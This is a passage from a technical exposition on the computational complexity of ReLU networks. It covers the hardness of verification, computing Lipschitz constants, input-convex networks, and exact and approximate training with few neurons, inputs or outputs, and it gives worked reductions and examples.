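Each neuron j on the hyperplane has weights λⱼu and bias λⱼβ, where u and β are the same for all of these neurons. When x crosses to the side where u·x + β is positive, the gradient of f changes by B·u, where B is the sum of aⱼ|λⱼ| over these neurons and aⱼ is the output weight of neuron j. f is affine exactly when B = 0 for every hyperplane, and convex exactly when no B is negative. It is zero everywhere exactly when it is affine and equals zero at the origin and at the d unit vectors. These tests take polynomial time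 for any number of inputs.

The first section's example, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − ½, has B = 1 on two of its lines and B = −1 on x₁ + x₂ = 1, so it is neither zero nor convex. In max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁), the two neurons share a line and their contributions to B cancel, so the function is affine. It is not zero, because its value at (1, 0) is 1.

The local check fails with a second hidden layer. A neuron there can be off along most of a first-layer hyperplane and on along a small piece of it, so one point no longer represents the whole hyperplane. Froese and colleagues add a hidden layer with a single neuron to a network f, which gives max(0, f(x)). This new network is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive. Deciding whether an ℓ-layer network computes a non-zero function is therefore W[ℓ − 2]-hard in d for every ℓ ≥ 3.

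If f is the biased network from the clique reduction, max(0, f(x)) is zero except for small bumps at the inputs that encode cliques. For the graph with edges 1–4 and 2–8, the bumps are at (1, 4) and (2, 8). If the graph had no edges, the function would be zero everywhere.

The bumps lead to two more hardness results. A function that is zero outside a bounded area and positive somewhere inside it is not convex, whereas the zero function is. An algorithm that tests 3-layer networks for convexity would therefore detect cliques, so testing convexity is also W[1]-hard in d. A 2-layer network cannot compute such a function because each of its bends continues along an entire hyperplane. Deciding whether some 2-layer network computes the same function as a given 3-layer network is therefore W[1]-hard too.

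Checking whether two networks compute the same function is also easier for shallow networks. The difference of two 2-layer networks is itself a 2-layer network, so applying the zero test to it settles the question in polynomial time. For deeper networks, the problem is hard even if one of the two is a fixed reference network.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant L, the size of a network's largest gradient, limits how fast the output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if L is known, evaluating the network once is enough to certify a classifier's decision. Suppose the sign of f(x) determines the decision. If f(x) = 2 and L = 4, no change to x smaller than ½ can alter the decision.

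Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L that takes little computation, but it is often far too large. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so its constant is 1. Its hidden and output layers each have constant √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still compute the same function, but the product grows to 1,024 and the certified range shrinks by the same factor.

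The Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance. The L₁ distance adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the L₂ distance is Euclidean, and the L∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The matching gradient size is the largest absolute entry for L₁, the Euclidean length for L₂, and the sum of the absolute entries for L∞. A network whose only gradient is (3, −4) has the constants 4, 5 and 7.

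Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the L₂ constant of a 2-layer network is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues extend this to every L_p distance and prove that it is W[1]-hard in d. They start from the sum of T spikes and stripes in the clique reduction, which can all be positive at once only if the graph has a suitable clique. Because these terms depend on different coordinates, their gradients point in different directions, so the proof adds an input y and replaces every coordinate x_c with x_c + T·y. Every positive term then contributes 8T or −8T to the slope in y, and at most 8 in total to the slopes in the other inputs.

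If there is a clique, all T terms rise together just below its labels, and the slope in y is 8T². If there is no clique, at most T − 1 terms are positive at any input, so the gradient has size at most 8(T − 1)(T + 1) = 8T² − 8. For two colours, T is 3, so the slope is 72 with a clique and the gradient has size at most 64 without one.

For ten colours, the two values are 24,200 and 24,192, so even an error of 1% would hide the difference. We can conclude little about approximation from this reduction. With three layers, approximation within any factor is hard too, because the constant of max(0, f(x)) is zero exactly when f is never positive. Approximation is therefore W[ℓ − 2]-hard for every ℓ ≥ 3, and NP-hard even with one input if the depth is unlimited. Exact computation is W[ℓ − 1]-hard for ℓ layers.

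### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Such a network computes a convex function, because sums with non-negative weights and the maximum with 0 both preserve convexity. Engineers use these networks in optimal control, among other areas.

A linear program can minimise the output of an input-convex network over a polyhedron. It has one variable for each hidden neuron, constrained to be at least 0 and at least the neuron's weighted sum plus bias. A variable can exceed its neuron's true output, but this never lowers the network's output because all later weights are non-negative. Verifying that the output stays above a limit therefore takes polynomial time.

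Checking an upper limit is harder, but a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so evaluating the network at all 2^d corners is enough, whatever its depth. With one input, this takes two evaluations, whereas the same task is NP-hard for general networks of unlimited depth.

Lipschitz constants benefit in a similar way. Removing the biases from an input-convex network does not change its constant. In the resulting network f₀, every neuron after the first hidden layer receives a non-negative sum and passes it on unchanged. So f₀ reduces to a single hidden layer:

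f₀(x) = max(0, g₁·x) + … + max(0, g_n·x),

where each gᵢ is a first-layer weight vector multiplied by its neuron's total effect on the output. The gradients of f₀ are the corners of the zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_n, so the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest vector in this zonotope.

Froese and colleagues compute two of the constants with linear programs whose variables are the coefficients tᵢ of a vector a in the zonotope. The L₁ constant requires the largest absolute entry of any such vector. Maximising each entry and its negative takes 2d linear programs, and therefore polynomial time. The L∞ constant requires the largest sum of absolute entries, which is the maximum of ±a₁ ± a₂ … ± a_d over all choices of signs. This takes 2^d linear programs and 2^d · poly(N) time. The proof also covers networks in which each neuron outputs the larger of two weighted sums. Their gradients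 form a more general polytope, but linear programs of polynomial size can still describe it.

For the networks here, each linear program maximises c·a for a fixed vector c. The maximum is f₀(c), so evaluating f₀ at c gives the same answer more simply than solving the program.

*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the geometry with the network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂). Its zonotope is a hexagon whose farthest corner from the origin is (2, 2).

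| Distance | Vectors c to try | Constant in the example | Complexity for input-convex networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 2d unit vectors and their negatives | f₀(1, 0) = 2 | polynomial time |
| L₂ | all vectors of length 1 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | W[1]-hard in d |
| L∞ | 2^d vectors with entries 1 and −1 | f₀(1, 1) = 4 | 2^d · poly(N) time |

The L₂ constant is harder to compute because the vectors c fill a whole sphere. The complexity of computing it was an open problem until 2026, when several groups independently proved that it is W[1]-hard. An AI pipeline also produced a proof. Das and colleagues prove hardness for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, including p = 2.

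The earlier clique reduction needs negative output weights for its spikes, so it does not apply here. For p = 2, Das and colleagues instead use two inputs per colour and represent each vertex by a point on a circle, such as (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) or (−4/5, 3/5). The polygon whose corners are these points and their opposites is a zonotope. The corresponding convex function, restricted to the circle, reaches its maximum exactly at the corners. A suitably weighted sum of these functions over all colours has a maximum on the unit sphere that selects one vertex of each colour. For each pair of colours, further neurons, with weights found by a linear program, add a small bonus if the two selected vertices are neighbours. The maximum is therefore slightly higher if the graph has a clique.

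### Approximating the largest vector in a zonotope

The best known exact algorithms for the L₂ constant check essentially all corners of the zonotope, but an approximation needs far fewer steps. Let a be the longest vector in the zonotope. A unit vector c at an angle θ from a gives f₀(c) ≥ c·a = |a| cos θ, which is at least (1 − θ²/2)|a|. So for a permitted relative error ε, it is enough to try a set of directions such that every vector lies within an angle of √(2ε) of at least one of them. In the plane, 23 evenly spaced directions guarantee at least 99% of the true value, however many neurons the network has. In d dimensions, the number of directions grows in proportion to ε^(−(d−1)/2).

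Published algorithms also handle other norms. Shenmaier (2018) gave a randomised sampling algorithm that works for any norm and succeeds with probability 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Taking the best of ten runs raises this above 99.99%. Froese and colleagues replace the n generators with on the order of d log d / ε² new ones, which produce almost the same zonotope with high probability. They then list the corners of the new zonotope. Their worst-case bound is higher than Shenmaier's, but they suggest the method might be faster in practice. Cao, Qi and Wang (2026) found a deterministic algorithm for the L_p norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity.

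The last column of the table gives the factor by which the bound grows, for d = 5, when the permitted error falls from 10% to 1%. Here C is a constant, T is the time to compute the norm of one vector, and g is a function of d alone.

| Algorithm | Running time | Growth for d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shenmaier | (1 + 2/ε)^d · poly(d, n) | about 80,000 |
| Froese and colleagues | (C · d log d / ε²)^(d−1) · T + poly(n) | 100 million |
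| Cao and colleagues | g(d) · ε^(−(d−1)/2) · poly(N, log(1/ε)) | 100, apart from logarithmic factors |

For any fixed error, all three algorithms are FPT in d, but every bound has d in the exponent of 1/ε. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm for the Euclidean case can avoid this by achieving every relative error ε in time g(d) times a polynomial in N and 1/ε. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) had found the same pattern for polytopes given by inequalities. That result did not settle the question for zonotopes, because a zonotope with few generators can need exponentially many inequalities.

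## Training with few hidden neurons

Training has to find a network's weights from m examples, whereas verification is given the weights. An exact algorithm trains networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time when the input dimension d and the neuron count k are both fixed. If k is fixed but d can grow, finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU.

### Guessing which examples switch each neuron on

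The algorithm comes from Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*. At a given example, a hidden neuron outputs either zero or an affine function of its own weights and bias. Training is difficult because one does not know in advance which of the two applies. The algorithm tries all the possibilities:

1. For each hidden neuron j, choose an output sign aⱼ, 1 or −1, and a set of examples at which the neuron is on. Only sets that a hyperplane can separate from the remaining examples are possible.
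2. Require uⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≥ 0 for the examples in this set and uⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 0 for the others.
3. The network's output at xᵢ is now the sum of aⱼ(uⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) over the neurons that are on there. Find the weights and biases that minimise the total loss under the constraints from line 2.
4. Repeat for every combination of signs and sets, and keep the best result.

Line 3 is a convex program, the minimisation of a bowl-shaped function subject to linear inequalities, provided that the loss is a convex function of the output, as squared loss is. The program has (d + 1)k variables and mk constraints, and solving it takes polynomial time. (Arora and colleagues' printed objective adds up a separate loss for each neuron. Froese and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on data dimensionality, apply the loss to the summed output, as the training problem requires.)

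In the training data from the first section, (0, 0) has label 0 and the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have label 1. With k = 2, one guess is that the first neuron has sign 1 and is on at the three points with label 1, while the second has sign −1 and is on only at (1, 1). The convex program then has six variables and eight constraints. One solution is u₁ = (1, 1), b₁ = 0, u₂ = (1, 1) and b₂ = −1, which gives the exact fit max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

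The possible sets can be counted in the same way as linear regions, with the roles of inputs and weights exchanged. For a fixed example xᵢ, the equation u·xᵢ + b = 0 describes a hyperplane through the origin in the (d + 1)-dimensional space of weights and biases (u, b). The m examples give m hyperplanes, and each cell between them corresponds to one way of splitting the examples.

For d = 2, these are planes in three dimensions. The first makes two cells. A plane with i others before it adds at most 2i, because they meet it in at most i lines through the origin. The total is at most

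2 + 2(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) = m² − m + 2.

A line can split the four corners of a square in 14 of 16 ways. The other two splits would separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In general, m points in d dimensions have at most m^d splits for d ≥ 2, and at most 2m for d = 1.

For d ≥ 2, each neuron has at most m^d splits and two signs, so the algorithm takes 2^k · m^(dk) · poly(N) time. The table shows the bound for 100 examples with two inputs, assuming a computer solves a thousand convex programs per second.

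| Hidden neurons k | Sign choices 2^k | Splits m^(dk) | Convex programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁴ | 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10⁸ | 400 million | 4.6 days |
| 3 | 8 | 10¹² | 8 trillion | about 250 years |

The hidden neurons are interchangeable, so a careful implementation could skip most repeated combinations. For three neurons, this would reduce the running time by a factor of about six, but it would still be more than 40 years. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound for three neurons by 2⁶ = 64. The algorithm runs in XP time for the combined parameter d + k. Fixing d alone does not make training tractable, because training is NP-hard with two inputs when k is unlimited.

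If the algorithm tried every subset of examples, including those that no hyperplane can separate, it would solve 2^((m+1)k) convex programs, or about 10⁹¹ for the three neurons above. But Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) observe in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that this number does not depend on d. With ten examples and two neurons, it is about 4.2 million, even if each example has a thousand coordinates. Since k is smaller than m, this makes training FPT in the number of examples, although that only helps with very small data sets.

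Some users prefer a loss that grows more and more slowly with the error, such as the square root of the error, because outliers then have less influence. Such a loss is not convex, so the program in line 3 may have many local minima. Froese and colleagues divide the program's feasible region further, according to whether the output is too high or too low at each example. Within each piece the total loss is concave, so its minimum lies at a corner. Each corner is where (d + 1)k of m(k + 1) hyperplanes meet. For one neuron, two inputs and 100 examples, there are C(200, 3) = 1,313,400 candidate corners for each split. Checking them takes much longer than solving a convex program, but the time is still polynomial for fixed d and k.

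### Fitting a single ReLU

With one hidden neuron, the algorithm solves at most 2 · m^d convex programs, which is polynomial only for fixed d. An algorithm whose running time is also polynomial in d would imply P = NP. Manurangsi and Reichman prove this for squared loss in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) by a reduction from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest given sets that together contain every element.

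The neuron has one weight w_S for each set S, and a weight of −1 means that S is chosen. Each training example acts as a demand on the weights. There is one demand for each element and one for each set:

max(0, 1 + the sum of w_S over the sets S that contain the element) = 0,

max(0, c + w_S) = c, where c is a small positive constant.

The neuron fits an element's training example if at least one chosen set contains that element. Choosing a set makes the neuron fail to fit that set's example, which adds c² to the error. The constants 1 and c are weights on two extra coordinates, and further examples keep them close to their intended values.

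For instance, let the elements be 1, 2 and 3 and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}. With w_A = w_B = −1 and w_C = 0, the neuron meets all three element demands and fails two set demands, so the error is 2c². No single set contains all three elements, so no choice of weights gives a lower error.

This works because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Once w_S is below −c, the output is zero, so each chosen set adds a fixed c² to the error, however negative its weight becomes. Without the ReLU, the task would be ordinary linear regression, which takes polynomial time.

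Dey, Wang and Xie (2018), in *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, independently proved that the problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from Subset Sum, and gave an approximation algorithm. If the neuron is off at an example with a large label, the error there is large, so the neuron should probably be on there. For a fixed whole number c ≥ 1, their algorithm considers only cases where the neuron is off at the examples with the smallest positive labels and at most c − 1 others. It solves on the order of m^c convex programs and returns an error of at most m/c times the minimum. For 1,000 examples and c = 2, that is a factor of 500. Goel and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of log(dm), or any fixed power of it, unless P = NP.

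Allowing a fixed additive error makes the problem easier. If all weight vectors and examples have length at most 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues brings the average squared error within ε of the minimum in 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) · poly(d, m) time. A random sample of on the order of k⁴/ε² examples represents the whole data set well enough, and the algorithm tries every combination of neurons being on or off for these examples. The running time is not exponential in the input dimension, but Goel and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because the time is exponential in k.

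### One ReLU and few inputs

The Set Cover reduction needs an input for every set, so it does not rule out an FPT algorithm in d. Froese and colleagues rule out such an algorithm, unless FPT = W[1], with a reduction from Multicolored Clique that uses only two inputs per colour. Their reduction works for every loss of the form |output − label|^q with fixed q ≥ 0, including squared loss (q = 2), absolute loss (q = 1) and the number of examples the neuron does not fit exactly (q = 0).

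The reduction turns each vertex into an example with label 1. The example is a point on the unit circle in the two coordinates that belong to the vertex's colour, and its other coordinates are 0. For every two vertices that cannot both be in the clique, because they have the same colour or are not neighbours, it adds many copies of the midpoint between their examples, all with label 0.

The graph from the verification reduction, with colours {1, 2} and {4, 8} and edges 1–4 and 2–8, gives these four vertex examples:

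- vertex 1 at (0, 1, 0, 0) and vertex 2 at (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0);
- vertex 4 at (0, 0, 0, 1) and vertex 8 at (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8).

The neuron max(0, 10x₂ + 10x₄ − 9) selects the clique {1, 4}. Its output is 1 at vertices 1 and 4. At vertices 2 and 8, the weighted sum plus bias is 8 − 9 = −1, so the output is 0. At all four midpoints, such as (0, 0.5, −0.3, 0.4) between vertices 1 and 8, the weighted sum plus bias is 0, so the output is also 0. The neuron's only errors are therefore at vertices 2 and 8, and they total 2.

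In general, a graph with n vertices has a clique with one vertex of each of the p colours exactly when an error of n − p is possible. If the error is at most n − p, the output must be clearly positive for at least p vertices, because each of the others adds about 1 to the error. If two of these p vertices were a forbidden pair, the weighted sum at their midpoint would be the average of their own sums, so it would also be clearly positive. The many copies of the midpoint would then push the error above n − p. No two of the p vertices are therefore a forbidden pair, so they form a clique.

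Since d = 2p, fitting one ReLU is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even when every example has at most four non-zero coordinates and a label of 0 or 1.

The hardness comes from having to choose which examples to fit poorly. If the loss is the largest error on any example, no such choice is needed, and Froese and colleagues show that the problem takes polynomial time for any number of inputs. Suppose that the labels are non-negative and the permitted error is γ. For an example with label y, the weighted sum plus bias must be at most y + γ. If y is greater than γ, the sum plus bias must also be at least y − γ. Otherwise, an output of 0 is acceptable, so there is no lower limit. These constraints are linear inequalities, so one linear program decides whether γ is achievable. A binary search over the labels finds the minimum γ by solving on the order of log m linear programs.

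### Fitting the examples exactly

A target error of zero also leaves a single ReLU no examples to sacrifice. With output sign 1, the neuron must be on at every example with a positive label and off, or at its boundary, at every example with label 0. The conditions are u·x + b = y for the first group and u·x + b ≤ 0 for the second, so training reduces to a linear program. (With sign −1, the labels change sign.)

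With two or more neurons, a positive label no longer determines which of them are on. Goel and colleagues prove that deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 2. Their reduction builds on one that Vu published in 1998. It starts from the problem of colouring the vertices of a hypergraph, whose edges can contain more than two vertices, with k colours so that no edge has only one colour. There is one input per vertex and one neuron per colour. Writing wⱼ(v) for the weight from vertex v to neuron j, the examples demand that

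max(0, w₁(v)) + … + max(0, w_k(v)) = 1 for every vertex v,

and that, for every edge, no neuron has a positive total weight over the vertices in that edge.

The first demand means that every vertex has a positive weight for some neuron, which determines the vertex's colour. If all vertices of an edge had the same colour, their total weight for that neuron would be positive, which would violate the second demand. Conversely, any valid colouring of a hypergraph with n vertices gives an exact fit if each vertex gets weight 1 for its own colour and −n for every other. For any given colour, each edge has a vertex of a different colour, whose weight of −n outweighs the other weights in the edge. These demands assume that every output weight is positive, so Goel and colleagues add examples that no other choice of signs can fit.

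This also rules out approximation within any factor unless P = NP, since an approximate answer would have to be exactly zero whenever the minimum is zero. However, the number of inputs again grows with the number of vertices. For small d, Froese and Hertrich prove that fitting examples exactly with four ReLUs is W[1]-hard in d. They start from the question of whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points, Q and P, meaning that every line segment from a point in Q to a point in P crosses at least one of the hyperplanes. Giannopoulos and colleagues had shown in 2009 that this question is W[1]-hard in d.

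Let z₁ and z₂ be the signed distances of a point from the two hyperplanes. In the hard instances, a solution can always have z₁ positive and z₂ negative on all of Q, while at each point of P the two have the same sign. Two ReLUs make a steep step,

step(z) = max(0, βz) − max(0, βz − 1),

which is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ 1/β. For large enough β, the four-neuron network step(z₁) − step(z₂) is therefore 1 on Q and 0 on P.

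In the training data, the points of Q have label 1 and those of P have label 0. Each segment between a point of Q and a point of P contains two more examples, one with label 1 near the end in Q and one with label 0 near the end in P, so the labels along it are 1, 1, 0, 0. To fit them, the network's output must bend downwards at one place on the segment and upwards at another. A downward bend requires a neuron with output weight −1, and an upward bend one with output weight 1. Every segment therefore crosses the hyperplane of at least one neuron of each sign. Among four neurons, one of the two signs occurs at most twice, and the hyperplanes of the neurons with that sign separate Q from P. For larger k, fitting additional examples far away can use up the extra neurons, so the result holds for every fixed k ≥ 4.

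Froese and Hertrich leave open whether the problem is FPT in d for two and three ReLUs with zero error. Their reduction cannot settle these cases because, even with three neurons, one sign occurs at most once, so a single hyperplane would have to cross every segment. A linear program can check whether such a hyperplane exists.

The answer is known for two hidden ReLUs if the output neuron is also a ReLU. A network of this kind can compute

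max(0, 1 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂)),

which is 1 where neither z₁ nor z₂ is positive and 0 where at least one of them is 1 or more. It can therefore pick out the points that lie on the correct side of both hyperplanes. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, use this architecture to prove that exact fitting is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues point out that the reduction adds only two dimensions to a separation problem that is W[1]-hard in d, so exact fitting is W[1]-hard in d too.

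A linear threshold neuron, an older type, outputs 1 if the weighted sum plus bias is positive and 0 otherwise. Exact fitting becomes hard with fewer threshold neurons than ReLUs, because one threshold neuron makes a complete step, which takes two ReLUs. Froese and Hertrich conclude that exact fitting is W[1]-hard in d with only two threshold neurons. The extra examples on the segments are unnecessary here, because the network's output can change only at a hyperplane. With one threshold neuron, exact fitting means separating two groups of examples by a hyperplane, which is again a linear program. If some error is allowed, the clique reduction for one ReLU also works for one threshold neuron, so that problem is W[1]-hard in d.

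| Hidden neurons | Zero error | Positive error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| one ReLU | polynomial time | W[1]-hard in d |
| two or three ReLUs | NP-hard; open whether FPT in d | NP-hard |
| four or more ReLUs | W[1]-hard in d | W[1]-hard in d |
| one threshold neuron | polynomial time | W[1]-hard in d |
| two or more threshold neurons | W[1]-hard in d | W[1]-hard in d |

### Why few neurons help verification but not training

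In verification, the weights are fixed, so there are at most 2^k activation patterns to check. In training, each neuron adds d weights and a bias as unknowns, and it can be on for some examples and off for others.

| | Verification | Training with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Given | weights and biases | m examples |
| Unknown | d input values | (d + 1)k weights and biases |
| On/off choices | k | mk |

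Verifying a network with 20 inputs and a single hidden neuron involves checking two activation patterns, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Training the same network on 100 examples can involve about 10²¹ different ways to split the examples into those that activate the neuron and those that don't.

One can even write the training of a single ReLU as a verification problem. Let z = u·x + b be the neuron's weighted sum plus bias at an example with label y ≥ 0. The absolute error is

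|max(0, z) − y| = y − max(0, z) + 2·max(0, z − y).

The examples are fixed, so z depends only on the unknown weights and bias. Adding up the errors of all m examples gives a 2-layer ReLU network with the d + 1 unknowns as inputs and two hidden neurons per example. An error of at most γ is possible exactly when this network's output is at most γ for some input. Training one neuron on 100 examples with two inputs each thus becomes a question about a network with three inputs and 200 hidden neurons.

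Training is therefore FPT in the number of examples, just as verification is FPT in the number of neurons. The networks being verified can be small, but a training set with only a few dozen examples is rarely useful.

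## Training with few inputs, and architectures that can be trained exactly

The exact algorithm for 2-layer networks takes about m^(dk) steps, so it runs in polynomial time only if the input dimension d and the number of neurons k are both fixed. Arora and colleagues asked whether fixing d alone would be enough. Froese and Hertrich proved that training is NP-hard even with two inputs when the number of neurons can grow with the data, so fixing d is not enough unless P = NP.

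### Two inputs

The proof is a reduction from Positive One-in-Three 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses with three variables each, the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that each clause has exactly one true variable. The reduction turns the clauses into points in the plane with labels 0 and 1 and sets the target error to zero.

The network has to build its output from levees. A levee is a straight strip on which the function is 1, with a slope down to 0 on either side. For a strip through the origin with slope s, let t = x₂ − s·x₁. Four neurons produce the levee

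max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2),

which is 1 where |t| ≤ 1 and 0 where |t| ≥ 2.

A selection gadget is a group of examples that four neurons can fit only with a levee, and only if the levee has one of a few prescribed slopes. Most of the examples lie on three closely spaced vertical lines. From bottom to top, the labels on each line are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. To fit them, the function must bend upwards, downwards, downwards and upwards, which uses all four neurons. Extra examples on the middle line fix the exact position of these bends. On each side of the levee, the function is affine between a line where it is 0 and a line where it is 1, so these two lines are parallel.

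Each side of the levee can still rotate, and a few more examples with label 0 prevent this. If the prescribed slopes are −1 and 1, these examples are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both permitted levees drop to 0 exactly at these points, while a levee with a slope between −1 and 1 would be positive at both.

The reduction stacks such gadgets far apart along the vertical axis. Each clause gets a gadget with three slopes, one for each variable that could be the true one. Each variable gets a gadget with slope −1 for "true" and slope 1 for "false". The network has 4(n + q) neurons for n variables and q clauses. Every gadget needs four bends at its own height on the axis, so the gadgets use every neuron, and the output must be a sum of levees, one per gadget.

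For each occurrence of a variable in a clause, there is one more example, with label 1. It lies where the clause's levee for that variable would cross the variable's "false" levee, and no other possible levee reaches it. The network must contain exactly one of these two levees, because its output at the example would be 0 with neither and 2 with both. So a clause selects a variable exactly when that variable is true. Since every clause selects one variable, exactly one of its variables is true.

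For a single clause with the variables v₁, v₂ and v₃, the clause gadget is centred at height 22 and the variable gadgets at −22, −44 and −66. There are 16 neurons and 137 examples. The last three examples are:

| Example with label 1 | Clause levee through it | Variable levee through it |
|---|---|---|
| (22, 0) | slope −1, selects v₁ | v₁ false |
| (44, 0) | slope −½, selects v₂ | v₂ false |
| (88, 22) | slope 0, selects v₃ | v₃ false |

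If the clause selects v₂, the clause's levee covers (44, 0), so v₂ must be true. The "false" levees of v₁ and v₃ must then cover the other two examples. If v₁ and v₂ were both true, the clause's levee would have to cover both (22, 0) and (44, 0), but it can pass through only one of them.

Adding coordinates that are always zero extends the result to every fixed d ≥ 2. Since the target error is zero, the reduction also rules out approximation within any factor unless P = NP.

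Arora and colleagues' wording also allows the weaker question of whether training can be done in m^f(d) · g(k, d) · poly(N) time for some functions f and g. The exponent of m depends only on d, but the dependence on k can be arbitrary. Such a running time would make training FPT in k for every fixed d. The question is open even for d = 2.

If d is not fixed, training is not FPT in d + k unless FPT = W[1], because it is W[1]-hard in d even for constant k. Froese and colleagues proved this hardness for one neuron. It also holds for four neurons if the fit must be exact.

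### One input

The following reduction from Subset Sum shows that exact fitting is NP-hard even for one input (d = 1) if the numbers can have many digits. The reduction does not come from a published paper, and Froese and Hertrich do not treat this case.

With one input, each neuron bends the function at a single point t. An upward bend of size B can come from a right-facing neuron, B · max(0, x − t), which is active to the right of t, or from a left-facing neuron, B · max(0, t − x), which is active to the left. To the left of all bends, only the left-facing neurons are active, so the function there is the sum of their terms B(t − x). The training examples can fix both the slope and the constant term of this leftmost piece.

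Let the weights be a₀, …, a_(n−1) and the target T. For each aᵢ, the examples prescribe two bends of size 3^i, one at a point Pᵢ and one at Pᵢ + aᵢ/3^i, with the Pᵢ far enough apart to keep the pairs separate. They also prescribe that the leftmost piece has slope −(1 + 3 + … + 3^(n−1)). In base 3, this sum has the digit 1 in every place, so exactly one neuron of each pair must face left. The constant term of the leftmost piece is then the sum of all 3^i · Pᵢ, plus aᵢ for each pair in which the second neuron faces left. If the examples prescribe a constant term equal to the sum of all 3^i · Pᵢ plus T, an exact fit exists exactly when some of the weights add up to T. Three examples on each piece are enough to fix the function, because 2n neurons can produce only 2n bends.

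With the weights 2 and 3, P₀ = 0 and P₁ = 10, the bends have size 1 at 0 and 2, and size 3 at 10 and 11. For T = 3, the leftmost piece is 33 − 4x, and four neurons fit the data:

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 2) + 3 · max(0, x − 10) + 3 · max(0, 11 − x).

For T = 4, all labels are larger by 1, and no network with four neurons fits them. Such a network can produce only the constant terms 30, 32, 33 and 35.

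This hardness disappears if two extra neurons are allowed. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, they can supply any affine function, so the direction in which the other neurons face no longer matters and only the number of bends counts. An algorithm can minimise that number in polynomial time by going through the examples from left to right and recording which slopes are reachable with how many bends. This gives the smallest sufficient number of neurons to within two. The reduction also needs bends of exponentially growing size, whereas the numbers in Froese and Hertrich's two-input reduction stay polynomially bounded.

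### Two outputs

With one output, the training problem is in NP. A certificate records which examples switch each neuron on, and a convex program then finds the weights. This requires rescaling each neuron so that its output weight is 1 or −1. A neuron that feeds two outputs has two output weights, and rescaling can fix only one of them. The other remains unknown and multiplies the neuron's own unknown weights, so training means solving equations that contain products of unknowns, even when the on/off choices are known.

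The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. For example, the answer for "X² = 2 and X > 0" is yes. The class ∃ℝ contains all problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time. It lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ differs from both.

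*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training 2-layer ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete even with two inputs, two outputs, zero error and only 13 different labels. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) had proved ∃ℝ-completeness for networks without ReLUs, but its proof relies on leaving out carefully chosen connections, and the instances it uses would be easy if all connections were present. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, who wrote that paper, conjectured that training fully connected networks is hard too. According to the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang had already proved completeness in 1992 for a version in which the problem instance fixes some of the weights.

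The proof by Bertschinger and colleagues starts from systems in which every equation has the form X + Y = Z or X · Y = 1. Like Froese and Hertrich's proof, it uses strips in the plane. Froese and Hertrich use the direction of a strip to encode a choice from a short list, whereas this proof fixes the directions and uses the slope of one side of the strip to encode a real number. A training example placed where several strips cross forces a linear relation between their slopes, which encodes the addition equations.

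The second output is needed to express products. A hidden neuron bends both outputs along the same line, so their slopes are related. In a simplified case with one input, suppose both outputs leave zero at the same point t < 0, the first must reach 1 at x = 0, and the second must reach 1 at x = 1. Their slopes are then s₁ = 1/(−t) and s₂ = 1/(1 − t), which gives the nonlinear relation 1/s₂ = 1/s₁ + 1. The actual gadget uses five neurons and a more careful arrangement of examples to obtain X · Y = 1.

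Training with two outputs is ∃ℝ-complete. Unless NP = ∃ℝ, it therefore has no certificate of polynomial length, and the search over on/off choices cannot extend to it. Solvers for NP problems also do not apply directly. The known exact methods for ∃ℝ-complete problems come from real algebraic geometry and take time at least exponential in the number of variables.

The optimal weights can also be irrational. For any algebraic number α (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), Bertschinger and colleagues construct a data set with rational coordinates that a network can fit exactly only if its weights come from a field of numbers containing α. Weights computed from α by ordinary arithmetic are enough. For α = √2, no rational weights fit the data exactly.

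Rounded weights may still fit the data closely enough in practice, and the completeness result does not rule out good heuristics such as gradient descent. Bertschinger and colleagues expect that an approximate version of the problem might be in NP, but know of no proof. They also leave open the exact complexity for one input and several outputs.

### Fitting a convex function exactly

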